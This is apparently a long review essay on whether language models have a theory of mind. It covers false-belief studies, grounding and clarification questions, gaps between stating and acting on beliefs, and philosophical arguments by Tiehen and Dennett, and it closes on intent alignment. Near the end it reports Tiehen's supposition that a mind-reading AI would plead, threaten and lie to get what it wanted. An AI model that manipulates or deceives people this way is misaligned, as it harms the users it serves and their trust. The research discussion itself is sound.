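Tsvilodub and colleagues see their results as suggestive evidence that models have a shared "social world model". Sahin and colleagues conclude that the models they studied solve false-belief tasks with general-purpose parts. These conclusions are compatible, because pragmatics and theory of mind could share machinery that isn't specifically social. The harm to object tracking suggests that at least some of the machinery is general-purpose.

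Each method is also likely to miss some of what the other finds. Tsvilodub and colleagues selected units by how much their responses differed between stories about minds and other stories. This would tend to exclude a unit that responds equally to false beliefs and outdated photographs, especially under their stricter rule, which compared the stories about minds with each kind of control separately. Sahin and colleagues looked for heads whose output changed the model's answer when swapped between two stories about Alice. Any part of the model that represents only that Alice has a view would do the same thing in both stories, so the swap wouldn't reveal it.

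The main evidence for machinery specific to minds is that disabling the units selected using false beliefs and players' reasons did more harm than disabling the control units. But units that respond more to stories about minds can have other uses, and these evidently also mattered for keeping track of boxes. Sahin and colleagues found no part that works only for beliefs, although they accept that one may exist. Neither study, then, has identified machinery used only for reasoning about minds. Whether a system needs such machinery to have a theory of mind depends on how the term is defined.

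The general mechanism may also have little to do with ordinary implicature. When Ben tells Ruth that he was at the dentist, neither of them has an outdated belief for those heads to detect. The picnic example would test this well, though neither study tried anything like it. Carla's belief about the weather is outdated only when she phones from the basement. If a model uses the same heads to interpret her remark, disabling them should impair its interpretation more in the basement version than in the kitchen-window version.

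Sahin and colleagues used open models with up to 27 billion parameters, and Tsvilodub and colleagues used open models with up to 72 billion, all far smaller than the strongest ones available in late 2026. Both studies measured which answer a model favoured without letting it reason in writing first. A model that writes "Alice didn't see the truck move" before answering can refer back to that sentence, so it may rely less on the heads that detected the mismatch in Qwen.

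## From inferring a mental state to acting on it

An agent could correctly identify its user's false belief and still delete the wrong file. In most theory-of-mind tests, a model only has to name a belief or pick an interpretation from a list. In a conversation, it also has to decide whether to answer, ask a question or point out a mistake. People make these decisions partly by keeping track of what they and the other person have already established.

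### Building common ground

Common ground is what people in a conversation take themselves to share. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined a claim as common ground when everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Two people can therefore both know something that isn't common ground between them, as when a man calls X "a fine friend" without realising that his listener also knows about X's betrayal.

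The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people add to their common ground, a process he called grounding. Speakers can't assume that a remark has been understood, so people keep giving each other evidence of understanding. After Ben says he was at the dentist, Ruth can acknowledge it ("Oh, poor you"), check what he meant ("So it isn't finished?") or ask a follow-up question ("Can you do it by noon?"). If she has misunderstood him, Ben can repair the misunderstanding by telling her that he wrote the report in the waiting room.

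*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people in 300 written conversations in which someone was teaching English, offering emotional support or asking for a donation. GPT-3.5 wrote its own version of each message from the teacher, supporter or fundraiser, given the conversation up to that point. On average, its messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to acknowledge something, check it or follow it up. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 11%. People checked what the other person meant in 3% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

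Telling the model to ask more questions didn't solve the problem. GPT-3.5 then asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, far more than people did, and often at different points in the conversation.

Preference tuning may be one cause. The more preference tuning Shaikh and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model, the less its choices of when to acknowledge, check or follow up resembled people's. In the tuning data, 14% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18% of the rejected ones. The data compared only single replies, so the comparisons didn't reflect whether a question would have led to a better answer two turns later.

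Logs of real conversations are harder to interpret. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification. The people in this comparison were the models' own users, who asked in 6% of their turns, while the models asked in 2%. In another set of conversations, where people played the assistant, they also asked in only 2% of turns. Their tasks, such as booking hotels, may have needed less clarification, but the threefold difference still doesn't show that models ask less than a human assistant would.

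Models gave users more than they had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Corrections and rephrasings made up 23% of users' turns with models and 7% with human assistants. Misunderstandings also tended to cluster. In one set of logs, the chance that a user's turn addressed a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% right after another such turn. One misunderstanding may not have caused the next, though, because some requests are difficult.

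The same researchers built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 of users' opening messages to chatbots. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always avoided asking questions when the test required none, but asked a suitable question in only about 2% of the cases judged to need one. That judgment is debatable, because the researchers selected the cases with a model trained on logs from older OpenAI systems to predict how users would continue the conversation. They counted "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, though an assistant could reasonably just answer it.

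### Who heard what, and when

Common ground is harder to track when people come and go. In *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) used a language model to generate 256 conversations in which characters leave and return. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee while Linda tells the others about her golden retriever. The model under test reads the whole conversation and has to say what breed Kailey thinks the dog is, list everyone who knows the breed, and say for each person whether they know it. The answers depend on who was there when Linda mentioned the breed.

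GPT-4, reasoning step by step, answered every question about a piece of information correctly in 26.6% of cases. When the researchers repeated the test four months later, it did so in only 14.8%. Graduate students did so in 87.5%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the students answered three kinds of question about each piece of information and the models answered five. A model that got each of the five right 77% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 27% of the time.

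Even so, someone who has worked out who heard about the dog should be able to answer every version of the question. GPT-4 and the other models often got one version right and another wrong. When they listed the people who knew something, they more often included someone who had been away than left out someone who had been there.

People also change their minds during a conversation. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested whether models can track both the old belief and the new one. In one scenario, Alex wants a restaurant table for the same evening and then learns that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. Six models correctly identified a character's new belief 63.9% of the time. They identified the earlier belief only 27.7% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

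The models correctly identified when the change happened 67.5% of the time, so they hadn't simply missed it. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 12.1% on earlier beliefs, so something must have biased it toward a wrong answer, most likely the character's new belief.

An assistant sometimes needs the old belief too. Once the user with the drafts learns that she sent Maria an earlier version, she may want help finding other decisions she made while she thought Maria had the final one. Nguyen and colleagues didn't give the test to people, and they used language models to write the conversations and check the questions, so some questions may be hard for anyone. The best of the six models, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 40.9% on earlier beliefs, and none was close to the strongest models of 2026.

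### Knowing what Mary knows

Explicit inference means correctly stating someone's mental state when asked, while applied inference means using that mental state to predict, judge or act without being asked about it. Matthew Riemer and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Position* (2024) between literal and functional theory of mind, and argue that existing benchmarks measure only the literal kind. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who can say that her opponent always plays rock has literal theory of mind, but she needs the functional kind to respond with paper.

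Riemer and colleagues had models play simple games against very simple partners, and found that a model could be good at predicting its partner but bad at responding, or the other way round. In Sohail and colleagues' game with the employer, DeepSeek's model was good at responding but bad at predicting.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compares explicit and applied inference using the same stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is likely to know about the mould. The second is whether she will pay or report the mould. For the third, the model is told that she paid and has to judge whether that was reasonable. None of the 1,147 stories states outright that the character is unaware of the problem. The table gives results for six of the 21 models. Guessing would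 score 50% on each question.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 50% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 98% | 58% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 67% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 64% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 74% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 84% | 60% |

A score of 10% can't come from guessing. Llama-3.1-405B must have been judging most characters by facts that only the reader knows, such as the mould. GPT-4o's written reasoning about another story shows how this happens. A venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o wrote that the snake was hidden, but still predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

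The scores for explicit inference may overstate how well the models understand people, though. The character is unaware of the problem in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would get 100%. Llama-3.2-1B scored 92% while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62%, which looks more like a difference in how readily they say "no" than in how well they understand people. Llama 2 got its perfect score on the faux pas test in much the same way. GPT-5 probably understands that Mary can't see into the can, but its 99% score is weak evidence that it does.

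Gu and colleagues tried three ways of improving the applied answers. Telling models in general terms to consider everyone's mental state hardly helped. Asking them to think step by step helped more, but GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all stayed below 40% on judgments. Adding the question about what the character knew, along with the model's own answer, to the prompt helped most. Claude's score rose from 67% to 97% on predictions and from 25% to 84% on judgments, while GPT-4o's rose from 50% to 83% on predictions but only from 15% to 42% on judgments.

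In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026), Saxena, Janzen and Maaß examined whether models fail at such questions because they lack an ability or because they don't use one they have. On the SimpleToM stories, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of questions about what characters knew but only 28.9% of questions about what they would do. A reminder like the one Gu and colleagues used raised the second figure to 63.2%. Combining the reminder with brief training on a related question and its answer raised it to 69.7%.

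Showing Llama the related question and answer worked nearly as well for predictions, at 66.0%, but lowered its score on judgments from 26.2% to 14.0%. Evidently, a model can get better at predicting what Mary will do without getting better at judging her fairly. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that examples may only teach a model which answers tend to be correct. This is a particular worry when the character is always unaware.

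The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On another set of stories, the three models in the study scored at most 8.5 percentage points higher on explicit questions than on applied ones. Results also differ between studies that use SimpleToM. Gu and colleagues had measured Llama-3.1-8B at 88%, 39% and 55% on the three questions, so its judgments were about as good as guessing in their study and much worse in the other. Differences in prompts and scoring could explain this, but they also make the exact size of the gap hard to trust.

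### When to ask and when to guess

Asking is often the best response to uncertainty about what someone means, but it takes time and can be irritating. Bila and colleagues built a game, Build What I Mean, that makes it possible to calculate when a question is worth asking. The model follows written instructions from two speakers, Pia and Lisa, to build structures from coloured blocks. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out a colour or a number. In one of these, the speaker asks for a stack of three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" to the left of it. The usual inference is that these should also be blue.

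The usual inference is always right with Pia but is right in only 4 of the 12 cases with Lisa. After each attempt, the model receives the structure the speaker had in mind, so it can learn how far to rely on the inference with each speaker.

A correct structure earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 10, and a question costs 5. The model can ask one question per instruction, and the answer is always correct. If p is the probability that the model's guess is right, and it makes no other mistakes, its expected scores are:

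- Guessing: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
- Asking: 10 − 5 = 5

Asking earns more on average than guessing when 5 is greater than 20p − 10, or when p is below 0.75. With Pia, p is 1, so guessing earns 10 points and asking earns 5. With Lisa, p is 1/3, so guessing loses about 3.3 points on average and asking earns 5. An ideal player who knows both speakers would therefore always ask Lisa about a missing detail and never ask Pia. The table shows what each strategy would earn on the 24 incomplete instructions.

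| Strategy | Points with Pia | Points with Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 120 | −40 | 80 |
| Always ask | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Ask only Lisa | 120 | 60 | 180 |

The player has to find out what each speaker is like, but this needn't take long. Suppose it considers a new speaker equally likely to be like Pia or like Lisa. Its first guess has a 2/3 chance of being right (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3), so it should ask. If the answer matches what it would have guessed, the probability that the speaker is like Pia rises to 3/4. Its next guess then has a 5/6 chance of being right, which is high enough to stop asking. If the answer doesn't match, the speaker must be like Lisa, and the player should keep asking.

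None of the three models played this way.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions, while Gemini and Claude questioned both speakers about equally often. If the accuracy figures cover all 40 instructions, GPT-5.1 earned about 184 points, Gemini 166 and Claude 225, out of a possible 340. Gemini would then have scored lower by asking about nearly every missing detail than GPT-5.1 did by hardly asking. Gemini also got 14% of the structures wrong despite its questions, so it must have made mistakes unrelated to missing details.

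In another version of the experiment, the models couldn't ask questions but rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. For incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were about 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's about 0.3 lower and Claude's about 0.1 lower. For complete instructions, each model's ratings were the same with both speakers. GPT-5.1 distinguished best between the two speakers in its ratings, but it did not act on the difference when it could ask questions.

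The models asked 168 questions in total, which works out at only four sessions each. It is also unclear how well people would play. In the human version of the task, participants lost no points for asking a question, but they got no reply. Half of them still asked at least one, and together they asked 297 questions about Lisa's instructions and 220 about Pia's. This suggests that people took account of who was speaking, but not that they would have found the best strategy.

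### Recognition or critique

GPT-5.1's parameters aren't public, so outside researchers can't examine what it computes about Lisa before it responds without asking. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for a similar gap in open models, mainly six with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Kwon used pairs of messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or critique. One sender might mention being proud of the birdhouse, while the other asks for blunt criticism, but both messages end with exactly the same words.

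Kwon trained probes on seven ways of expressing each wish and tested them on an eighth. The probes identified what the sender wanted almost perfectly in all six models, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. The probes also worked when the sender didn't state the wish. For example, a sender who mentions that a birdhouse is a birthday present for their mother probably wants recognition, while one who mentions that it is going into a portfolio probably wants critique. The probes were right about such cases 87% to 95% of the time, although counting words alone gave 65%.

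Yet three of the six models often offered feedback to people who only wanted recognition. Kwon then steered the models by adding a fixed pattern to their activations as they generated text. The pattern came from a classifier that distinguished wanting feedback from wanting recognition.

| Model | Replies without unwanted feedback, normally | Replies without unwanted feedback, steered |
|---|---|---|
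| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |

The other three models already avoided unwanted feedback 82% to 93% of the time, so steering had little to improve.

Steering also made the models less likely to give critique to people who had asked for it. The share of these people who received any fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. Kwon found that random patterns of the same strength didn't have the same effect, and that the steering pattern was quite different from one that tracked whether a reply contained feedback. But at least in the Qwen models, which hardly criticised anyone after steering, it seems to have changed the default response rather than matched responses to what each sender wanted.

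Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted worked about as well as steering, raising its score from 65% to 93%. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the score to 45%, apparently because it encouraged the model to help. Gu and colleagues' general instruction to consider people's mental states had been similarly ineffective.

Kwon worked alone and with small models, so other researchers need to repeat the study, ideally with larger ones. A model that offers unrequested feedback may still have understood the person, since even a proud builder may want to hear that the roof leaks. Kwon doesn't claim that models should always withhold such feedback.

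### Missing, not triggered or not connected

A model that can say what someone believes but doesn't act on it may be unable to work out what follows from the belief. Or it may be able to, but only do so when something in the prompt triggers it. A third possibility is that the model reaches the right conclusion, but the conclusion has too little influence on what it does.

The effect of reminders is the best evidence that models can reason from a character's knowledge but often don't do so unprompted. With a reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on judgments rose from 25% to 84%, which would be unlikely if it couldn't connect Mary's ignorance to whether she acted reasonably. However, a reminder both indicates that the character's knowledge is relevant and puts the answer about it in the prompt, so the model has less to work out for itself.

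Some failures do look like missing abilities. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B still misjudged most characters after the reminder. Saxena and colleagues also tested models on how people's mental states change from one scene to the next, and gave the models a table listing those states. Even with the table, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42%, Llama-3.1-8B 22% and gpt-oss-20b 14.5%, while guessing would score about 13%. These models evidently needed more than a reminder of what the characters thought, though a better prompt or more training might have helped.

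Kwon's probes and GPT-5.1's confidence ratings are the best evidence for a missing connection between inferring a mental state and acting on it. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe could read the sender's wish perfectly at layer 24, but steering there made almost no difference. Steering worked only in later layers. Kwon points out that the same might be true of any information in a model, including information the model uses normally. GPT-5.1 rated its confidence and decided whether to ask in separate sessions, and having to give a rating may have made it consider the speaker more carefully. If preference tuning discourages questions, as it seemed to in the model that Shaikh and colleagues trained, GPT-5.1 could have been unsure about Lisa and still not asked.

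Researchers could test these explanations by having a model estimate, before each decision in Build What I Mean, how likely its guess is to be right. If the estimate is still 90% after Lisa has misled it several times, the model hasn't learned what she is like. If the estimate is 33% and the model starts asking her, it had the ability but needed a prompt to use it. If the estimate is 33% and the model guesses anyway, the estimate isn't guiding its decision. That last result could also mean the model miscalculated when to ask, so the researchers should repeat the test after telling it to ask whenever the probability is below 75%.

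## What would count as having a theory of mind

Two researchers could accept every published result about GPT-4 and still disagree about whether it has a theory of mind, because they may not mean the same thing by the term. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, separate three claims that people make when they credit a model with one:

- The model gives the same answers as people about what someone thinks or wants.
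- It also works out those answers in the same way as people.
- That way of working them out is a theory, meaning a model of how mental states lead to actions, which can be run backwards to infer the mental states.

Each claim includes the one before it, so evidence for the first may not support the third. Hu and colleagues compare this to multiplication. A program that looks up products in a table gives the right answers without multiplying anything. If its developers add an entry whenever someone catches a mistake, its scores will keep rising while its method stays the same. Companies that retrain their chatbots on test questions the chatbots got wrong may likewise be raising scores without improving the method behind them.

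Much of the dispute over false-belief tests comes from this ambiguity. Kosinski showed that GPT-4 often gives the same answers as people, and Ullman tested whether models reach those answers the way people do, so both could be right. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, think researchers should concentrate on how models reach their answers, but they accept that altered stories can mislead too. For example, a story may mention the label so pointedly that it seems to matter.

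### Theory or simulation

Nobody is sure how people infer mental states, which makes it difficult to say whether a model does the same. According to theory-theory, people rely on a tacit theory of how mental states cause behaviour. They know that people act on their beliefs to get what they want, so they expect Sally to look for her chocolate where she believes it is. According to simulation theory, people use their own minds to simulate someone else's. They imagine having left the chocolate in the basket and not having seen Anne move it, and expect Sally to look where they would. One rival explanation of Sarah the chimpanzee's choices, that she picked what she would have done herself, is close to this. A third possibility is that people perceive some mental states more or less directly.

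People may well do all three. If they mostly simulate other people's minds, a language model with an excellent theory of how beliefs cause actions would work differently from them, and people themselves might not meet the third standard.

### Fruit and films

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, drop the requirement that a model resemble people. Their sceptical argument goes roughly like this:

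1. A theory of mind is a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour.
2. A system with such a model will combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It will do so in the same way in situations that differ only on the surface. And its predictions of actions will fit its inferences about mental states.
3. GPT-4o does the first of these things but not the other two.
4. So GPT-4o doesn't have a theory of mind.

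To test premise 3, they wrote scenarios about Jason, a man standing next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt describes what they really contain, what Jason thinks they contain and which fruit he likes, and asks which one he would open. The researchers tried all 243 combinations and compared GPT-4o's answers with those of a simple program that assumes Jason wants fruit he likes but won't walk further than necessary. GPT-4o's answers fitted this program better than they fitted versions of it that left out some of these factors. But the test was easy, because the program predicts "box" 85% of the time. Jason should walk to the basket only if he thinks it has fruit he likes and the box doesn't.

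They then moved the same problem to a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each lasts two hours, so nobody can see both. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. The earlier film corresponds to the box and the later one to the basket. A model that has a general way of reasoning about beliefs, desires and costs should therefore give similar answers to matching cases in the two settings. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's answers about fruit predicted its answers about films.

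| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between fruit and films |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What he believes | 0.78 |
| What he wants | 0.18 |
| What he believes and wants, together | 0.39 |

The correlation of 0.48 is hard to interpret because one answer is right most of the time. Suppose GPT-4o had named one option each time, and had chosen the more distant one in 15% of cases in both settings. A correlation of 0.48 would then mean that its answers matched in about 87% of cases, compared with 74.5% if its answers in the two settings were unrelated. But in the cases that needed reasoning, where it chose the basket for Jason, it would have carried that reasoning over and chosen the later film only 56% of the time.

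The two settings may also not be quite equivalent. Many people would sooner walk 50 steps than wait an hour and a half, so a careful reader might be less certain that someone would wait for the later film. Muchovej and colleagues think this change from walking to waiting probably explains why GPT-4o fitted their program less well on films. It explains the 0.18 for desires less convincingly, since someone who passes up the nearer option shows much the same preference in either setting.

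In their last test, Muchovej and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's inferences about mental states were consistent with its predictions of actions. Suppose Jason thinks the box contains apples and the basket oranges, and he crosses the room. If GPT-4o infers that he dislikes apples, it should also predict that a man with those beliefs who dislikes apples will cross the room. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should infer, given its own predictions of actions, and compared this with its actual inferences. They also checked, more leniently, whether the mental states it inferred would lead it to predict the action they were meant to explain. GPT-4o fell short of a near-perfect score on both checks, for fruit and for films. The researchers conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but an imperfect score isn't enough to establish that.

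People might not get near-perfect scores either. Muchovej and colleagues don't report giving these tests to people, and adults in other experiments reached for a hidden roll of tape that they knew the speaker couldn't mean. If a theory of mind required near-perfect consistency, many people might not have one. It would be more informative to know whether GPT-4o is much less consistent than a typical person.

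The results are also limited to one old model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Muchovej and colleagues tested in November 2024. They expect other language models to do no better, but they didn't test any.

### Whether language models can learn about causes

Muchovej and colleagues allow that a future language model might develop a theory of mind. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), the philosopher Justin Tiehen argues that no standard language model can, however well it does on tests. The argument has five premises and draws three conclusions from them:

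1. No system can learn what causes what from purely statistical data unless it starts with some assumptions about causes.
2. Language models learn from purely statistical data and start with no such assumptions.
3. So language models don't understand causation.
4. A theory of mind is a theory about what mental states cause and what causes them.
5. So language models have no theory of mind.
6. To perform a speech act, such as asserting or requesting something, a speaker must have intentions about the hearer's mental states.
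7. Nobody can have such intentions without a theory of mind.
8. So language models can't perform speech acts, and what they write has no speaker meaning.

Premise 1 comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia in Spain between 1600 and 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that droughts explain this, because a long dry spell leads people to pray and also tends to end in rain. In Pearl's notation:

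- P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)
- P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

The "do" means that someone makes the prayer happen instead of just observing it. Anyone who hears the church praying should expect rain, even though praying can't bring it. A list of prayers and rainy days fits both explanations, so a system couldn't learn which is right from such data, however much it had.

Premise 2 is much weaker because text, unlike a list of this kind, is full of people reporting what they did and what happened next. "I told her the meeting had moved, so she went to the other room" describes an intervention on someone's belief and its effect on her behaviour. Pearl has accepted this point. He used to argue that learning systems were stuck on the lowest rung of a "ladder of causation", where they could learn what goes with what but not what would happen if someone acted, or what would have happened if they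 had acted differently. When Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked him about ChatGPT, he replied that these restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He also agreed that reinforcement learning, which developers use in training most conversational agents, gives a machine data on interventions.

Tiehen cites this interview in support of the argument, and it partly helps, because Pearl still denied that ChatGPT has a causal model. He had coached it to reason correctly about a prisoner facing two riflemen, either of whose shots would have been enough to kill him, but he expected it to need the same coaching again for a problem about inoculations with the same structure. But Pearl was describing what one chatbot had learned by 2023, and Tiehen needs to show that no standard language model could learn a causal model. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change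 his mind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this, arguing that a powerful enough learner can pick up causal reasoning from records of other people's decisions and their results.

A sceptic can reply that a model learns from such records only how people talk about causes. Tiehen explains good scores on theory-of-mind tests this way. A child who sees Joanna crying has to infer her pain, which nobody can see. When a model reads "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the words "crying" and "pain" are both in the text. The model can learn which words go together and answer questions about Joanna without inferring a hidden cause.

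Tests of causal reasoning don't easily settle this. *Communications of the ACM* reports that in a study by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, language models gave correct causal arguments about 97% of the time on basic tasks and 86% on harder ones, but a model might do that by knowing how people write about causes. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein describe an experiment by Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick that is a little harder to explain that way. GPT-4 read about a bundle of cloth on a stick and judged whether it was a mop. Like people, it gave more weight to the object's structure and how someone used it than to what its maker had intended. One would expect this from a causal model, in which the maker's intention matters mainly because of the object it led to. But Musker and Pavlick don't conclude that GPT-4 has such a model.

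The word-association explanation works best for stories that mention thoughts and feelings. It works less well for GPT-5's success in the game against an employer, where GPT-5 could not copy the words from a story. GPT-5 may have succeeded partly by being unpredictable, but results like this are a bigger problem for Tiehen than another pass on the Sally-Anne test.

Premise 4 is theory-theory, which Tiehen assumes without defending it against simulation theory. If people can understand Sally by imagining themselves in her place, as simulation theory holds, they may not need to grasp causal laws. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes *causal* theory of mind, an understanding of mental states as causes of behaviour, from *associative* theory of mind, a set of learned links between signs of mental states and behaviour. Even if Tiehen is right about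 causation, language models could still have the associative kind.

Premise 6 is close to Grice's definition of speaker meaning. Tiehen imagines a church in Murcia whose chatbot answers prayer requests and writes "Please God, make it rain" whenever someone mentions a drought. The words have their ordinary meaning, but on Tiehen's view the chatbot isn't praying, because it has no idea that anybody might understand the request and act on it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* and argue that models lack the intentions that even literal meaning requires. Tiehen takes no position on whether models have intentions and denies only that they can have intentions about minds.

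Other accounts of speech acts require less of a speaker. Tiehen concedes that if asserting something means expressing a belief, a speaker may not need any idea of what a belief is. Geurts's account, in which speakers take on commitments, might not require mindreading either, although it is unclear how anyone would hold a chatbot to a commitment.

Tiehen also predicts that a system that understood people would use that understanding all the time, by pleading, bargaining, threatening and lying to get what it wanted. Tiehen would count regular behavior of this kind as far better evidence of a theory of mind than test scores. But its absence would be weak evidence against one. A model might have no goals that lying would serve, its training might discourage lying, or it might not always use its theory of mind, just as people don't always use theirs.

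### Treating something as a believer

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics. From the design stance, she assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that a machine, or anything else, really has beliefs if this last method predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationism.

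This doesn't make everything a believer. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing, because we already knew it would stay there. A thermostat barely qualifies as a believer. Human beings qualify easily, although Dennett points out that nobody is perfectly rational. When people deceive or contradict themselves, he says, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

Interpretationism, a theory of what it takes to have beliefs, extends naturally to the ability to attribute them. On this view, a system has a theory of mind if the best way to predict its behaviour is to suppose that it has beliefs about what other people believe and want. It doesn't matter what the system is made of or whether it understands causation in the abstract, but inconsistency does matter. If GPT-4o concludes that Jason dislikes apples and then predicts his actions as if he liked them, we can't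 predict much by supposing that it has a view about his tastes. So Muchovej and colleagues' results count against GPT-4o on this view too, though this is a matter of degree.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in the 2026 version of their paper, find the case for interpreting language models as having beliefs and goals suggestive but inconclusive. Coding agents make plans, follow them and revise them when a test fails, and it is natural to explain this by their beliefs about the code and what they are trying to achieve. But their goals come from a user's instructions, they often start each session without any memory of the last, and their behaviour may come from a mix of competing influences in their training. There is also a risk of taking convenient language too seriously. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) observes that people say a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, though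 they don't mean it literally.

Functionalists care more about what happens inside. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. Tiehen gives a toy example in which damage to the body causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. "Pain" then names whatever state the damage causes and that in turn causes anxiety. Similarly, a model would represent Sally's belief if one of its internal states changed with what Sally had seen and in turn shaped the model's predictions of what she would do, say and be surprised by. Researchers can look for such states with probes and causal interventions. The lookup table would fail this test because it has a separate entry for every story and no internal state that the stories share. It would also be impossible to build, since a story with 50 details that could each go two ways has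 more than a quadrillion versions.

### A perfect predictor

A hypothetical agent predicts every speaker perfectly. It can tell that Ben hasn't finished the report, that Carla isn't joking when she phones from the basement, and what each will say next. Engineers trace its calculations and find no part that works only on minds. The parts that handle Sally's belief also handle outdated photographs and copied lists, as do some of the attention heads that Sahin and colleagues studied.

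This agent would fail a standard that required it to match human answers, because people often misjudge one another and it makes fewer mistakes. It would probably also fail one that required it to work as people do, since it has no counterpart to their theory-of-mind network. But it would be odd to deny that it has a theory of mind just because its parts have other uses. People use their memories for shopping lists as well as faces, and they can still remember faces.

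Whether an agent has a causal model of people depends on what it can predict. Suppose help-desk staff mostly say "don't worry" to customers who are already upset. These customers will tend to be more upset afterwards than other customers, even if the words calm them a little. An agent that only listens can use the phrase to predict who will be upset, without knowing what effect the phrase has. An agent that talks to customers has to know what would happen if it said "don't worry" itself. If it can predict how each person would respond to anything it might say, including things nobody has said before, it is hard to see what knowledge of causes it could be missing.

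An agent could predict behaviour perfectly and still not have a theory of mind. Dennett discusses an objection from Robert Nozick about Martians who predict human behaviour by calculating the movements of every particle. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, the Martians foresee each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. Dennett argues that they have missed a real pattern if they don't see that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways. An agent that worked like this would know that Sally's hand would end up in the basket without representing that she thinks her chocolate is there.

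The general-purpose agent and the particle calculator make the same predictions, but only the agent has a theory of mind. This is because it represents what Sally thinks and wants, and uses those representations in the same way whether she is looking for chocolate, choosing a film or answering a question. GPT-4o's conclusions about what Jason believed partly met this condition, but its conclusions about what he wanted hardly carried over from fruit to films.

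## Inferring intent as a part of alignment

An agent that knows what Sally thinks and wants could use that knowledge to bring her the chocolate, to hide it from her, or for nothing at all. An intent-aligned agent would try to bring it to her. The argument that intent alignment takes something like a theory of mind is short:

1. Instructions leave out much of what people want.
2. An agent can do what people want only if it fills in what they left out.
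3. To fill it in, the agent has to infer what they want, and often what they believe.
4. So an agent can't reliably do what people want without inferring mental states.

Premise 1 has good support, at least for programming. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that turned out to be necessary.

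Premise 3 is easier to dispute, because developers could give an agent rules for common gaps, such as never deleting a file without a backup, and have it ask about everything else. This would reduce how much the agent has to infer, but it would still have to infer some things. Rules have exceptions that depend on what a particular user wants, and an agent has to notice a gap before it can ask about it.

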